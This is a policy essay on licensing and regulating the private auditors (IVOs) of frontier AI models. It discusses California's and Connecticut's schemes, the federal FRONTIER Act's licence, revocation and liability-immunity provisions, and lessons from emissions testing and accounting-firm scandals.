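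The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes making much of the voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was not independent or skilled enough. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told the state Senate in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

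The report recommends helping to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. If developers can choose how much auditing to buy, the surcharge gives them a reason to buy less, which could work against the report's other recommendations. A charge based on a developer's revenue would raise the same money without making a thorough audit more expensive.

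Four outside experts advised on the report, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One was Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

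### Will auditors compete on leniency?

In Hadfield's regulatory markets, the government sets the result it wants, for example that no model gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers hire private regulators, which choose how to achieve that result. One might test each model for weeks before release, while another might use software that detects dangerous requests as they arrive. The government checks whether each private regulator achieves the result and withdraws the licences of those that don't.

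Suppose the weeks of testing cost a developer $20 million a year and the software costs $12 million. If both prevent the harm equally well, developers will choose the software, and competition will have made it cheaper to keep people safe. But developers may still choose the software if it misses half of the dangerous requests. Competition then rewards leniency, and the government can prevent this only if it can measure how much each method misses.

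Vehicle inspections provide some evidence that competition for customers makes inspectors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 privately run testing stations in New York. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The state limited what stations could charge, so they could not easily compete on price. AI auditors would be freer to do so, which might weaken the effect, but a developer has far more to gain from a lenient audit than a driver has from a lenient inspection.

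Because of this danger, supporters of regulatory markets want the government to license the private regulators and judge them by results. Judging by results should work best for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as false medical advice. For rare catastrophes, the government would need another measure, such as how often its own testers get past the filters that a private regulator has approved. This testing requires skilled public staff, although regulatory markets were attractive partly because governments would need fewer of them.

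Connecticut will try a version of private verification first, in a pilot with up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, an AI law passed in spring 2026 set up the multi-year pilot under the state's consumer protection department, and certification would not fully protect a company from liability. The pilot could produce useful evidence if the department had a second team repeat some of the IVOs' tests and compared the IVOs' pass rates. A high pass rate alone would be weak evidence that an IVO was lenient, because careful companies might prefer the same IVO.

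### The federal licence

The FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would require an IVO to pass two tests to get a licence. The IVO must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the company it audits. This could exclude a consultancy that sells AI services to other companies, and perhaps a nonprofit that relies on free use of models. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must also find every element of the IVO's plan adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses have acceptable protection against catastrophe. No plan can ensure that, because an auditor can find and report a fault but can't repair the model.

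Under the bill, protection is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. An IVO that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect $20 billion of harm and approve the model. An IVO that put it at 5% would expect $100 billion of harm and reject the model. Nobody can prove either estimate wrong, so a developer could look for an IVO that tends to estimate the risk as low. The Under Secretary could limit this by publishing common methods for estimating the risk.

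Six findings would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- A model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protection.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

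The fourth ground for revoking an IVO's licence is based on results. An IVO can keep its licence if it identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair, but the developer failed to make it. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news and to keep watching a model after approving it. But if attackers invent a new way past a weapons filter, an IVO could lose its licence for missing something that no competent auditor would have found. IVOs might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials would then struggle to find the serious ones. It would be fairer to revoke the licence only if the IVO had also fallen short of good practice.

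The bill gives officials the powers they need to inspect finished audits. They can demand an IVO's supporting records and order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" its findings. But the bill doesn't require them to inspect a minimum number of audits, or require a different IVO to do the new assessment. An IVO that checked its own work would have little reason to find fault with it. The Under Secretary could have staff read the records behind every report and send a second team, unannounced, to repeat a few of the tests.

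### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have meant to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit, so even a reckless IVO would usually keep its immunity.

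People suing an IVO would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. They could not demand the IVO's records until a judge had considered whether to dismiss the case, although those records would be the most likely place to find evidence of its intentions. A company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, because it had suffered no physical injury.

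There are good reasons to limit auditors' liability. An auditor worth $30 million could not compensate the victims of a disaster that cost billions. Without some protection, many capable organisations might refuse to audit the most dangerous models, and those that accepted might qualify their statements so heavily that their reports were useless. Insurers, who know little about AI risks, might not cover auditors. Victims could still sue the developer, which decided to release the model and has far more money.

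But immunity also reduces what an auditor can expect to lose by filing a false report. For example, an auditor might own $18 million and expect to earn another $12 million from future audits. Reporting a fault would cost it $2 million in lost business, and it has a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent. If it can lose only its licence, and therefore its future earnings, its expected loss from silence is $1.2 million, which is less than it would lose by reporting. If a court can also take everything it owns, the expected loss from silence rises to $3 million, which is more than it would lose by reporting. Liability of $10 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper than silence, because the expected loss would be $2.2 million.

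Lawsuits can force a company to hand over its internal messages, so they also uncover facts that inspectors miss. The part of the bill on IVOs forbids them to mislead knowingly but sets fines only for developers. A separate federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government, but it does not cover carelessness. An IVO that did poor work would therefore risk little more than losing its licence.

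The immunity covers losses from a catastrophe that has happened, but it also seems to leave out the lawsuit that a candid auditor has most reason to fear. If an IVO wrongly reported that a model was dangerous and the report delayed its launch, the developer could apparently still sue, because its losses would come from the report. An auditor with limited money might then worry more about offending a rich client than about missing a danger to the public.

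Congress could reverse this by protecting any report made in good faith from lawsuits by the developer, and making careless auditors pay victims up to a fixed limit. Germany has a similar limit for financial audits, capping the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence. Brundage and colleagues also favour targeted legal protection for auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice and no gap in liability opens up. A limit low enough to insure would let small organisations take part, and their insurers would have their own reason to check the audits.

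### When there are too few auditors to punish one

A court convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then the firm had lost its clients and staff and collapsed, leaving four large accounting firms. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. They had reason to fear that a conviction would destroy KPMG too and leave only three large firms.

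A regulator of frontier AI auditors could face the same problem much sooner. Suppose there are five developers and three licensed IVOs, each able to handle two developers. If one IVO loses its licence, the other two can cover only four developers. With four IVOs, the regulator could remove one and still have every developer audited. An IVO that knows it is irreplaceable can ignore warnings, so the government needs spare auditors to make its threats believable.

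The FRONTIER Act deals with a shortage of IVOs only at the start. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with free capacity got its licence. But if an IVO later lost its licence and no other had room, its clients would be breaking the law through no fault of their own. An official who wanted to avoid that could decline to make the finding that requires revocation. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

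Regulators can also use penalties that do not close an auditor. They could bar the individuals responsible, forbid the auditor to take new clients or appoint a monitor to approve its reports. Brundage and colleagues propose separate endorsements for different specialties, which would let a regulator stop an IVO from auditing biological risks but allow it to continue auditing cybersecurity. Even a limited penalty can put an auditor out of business, however. In 2006, Japan suspended much of the work of ChuoAoyama, one of its largest accounting firms, for two months after a fraud at a client. Many clients left, and the firm closed the following year.

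If the government revokes an IVO's licence, it needs a replacement ready. It could require each developer to keep a second IVO familiar with its systems, or have CAISI take over for a few months. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web, and a similar American list could supply people at short notice. The regulator would also need staff to review the models the former auditor had approved, starting with the most dangerous.

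Those staff would come from the same small group as the auditors, and people in that group move easily between AI companies and government. By the time *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's guide to carrying out California's frontier AI law, appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governments could enlarge the group by paying for training and letting new auditors work under licensed ones before auditing a developer alone. Until there are more auditors, a regulator may have to keep a mediocre one in business and repeat more of its work.
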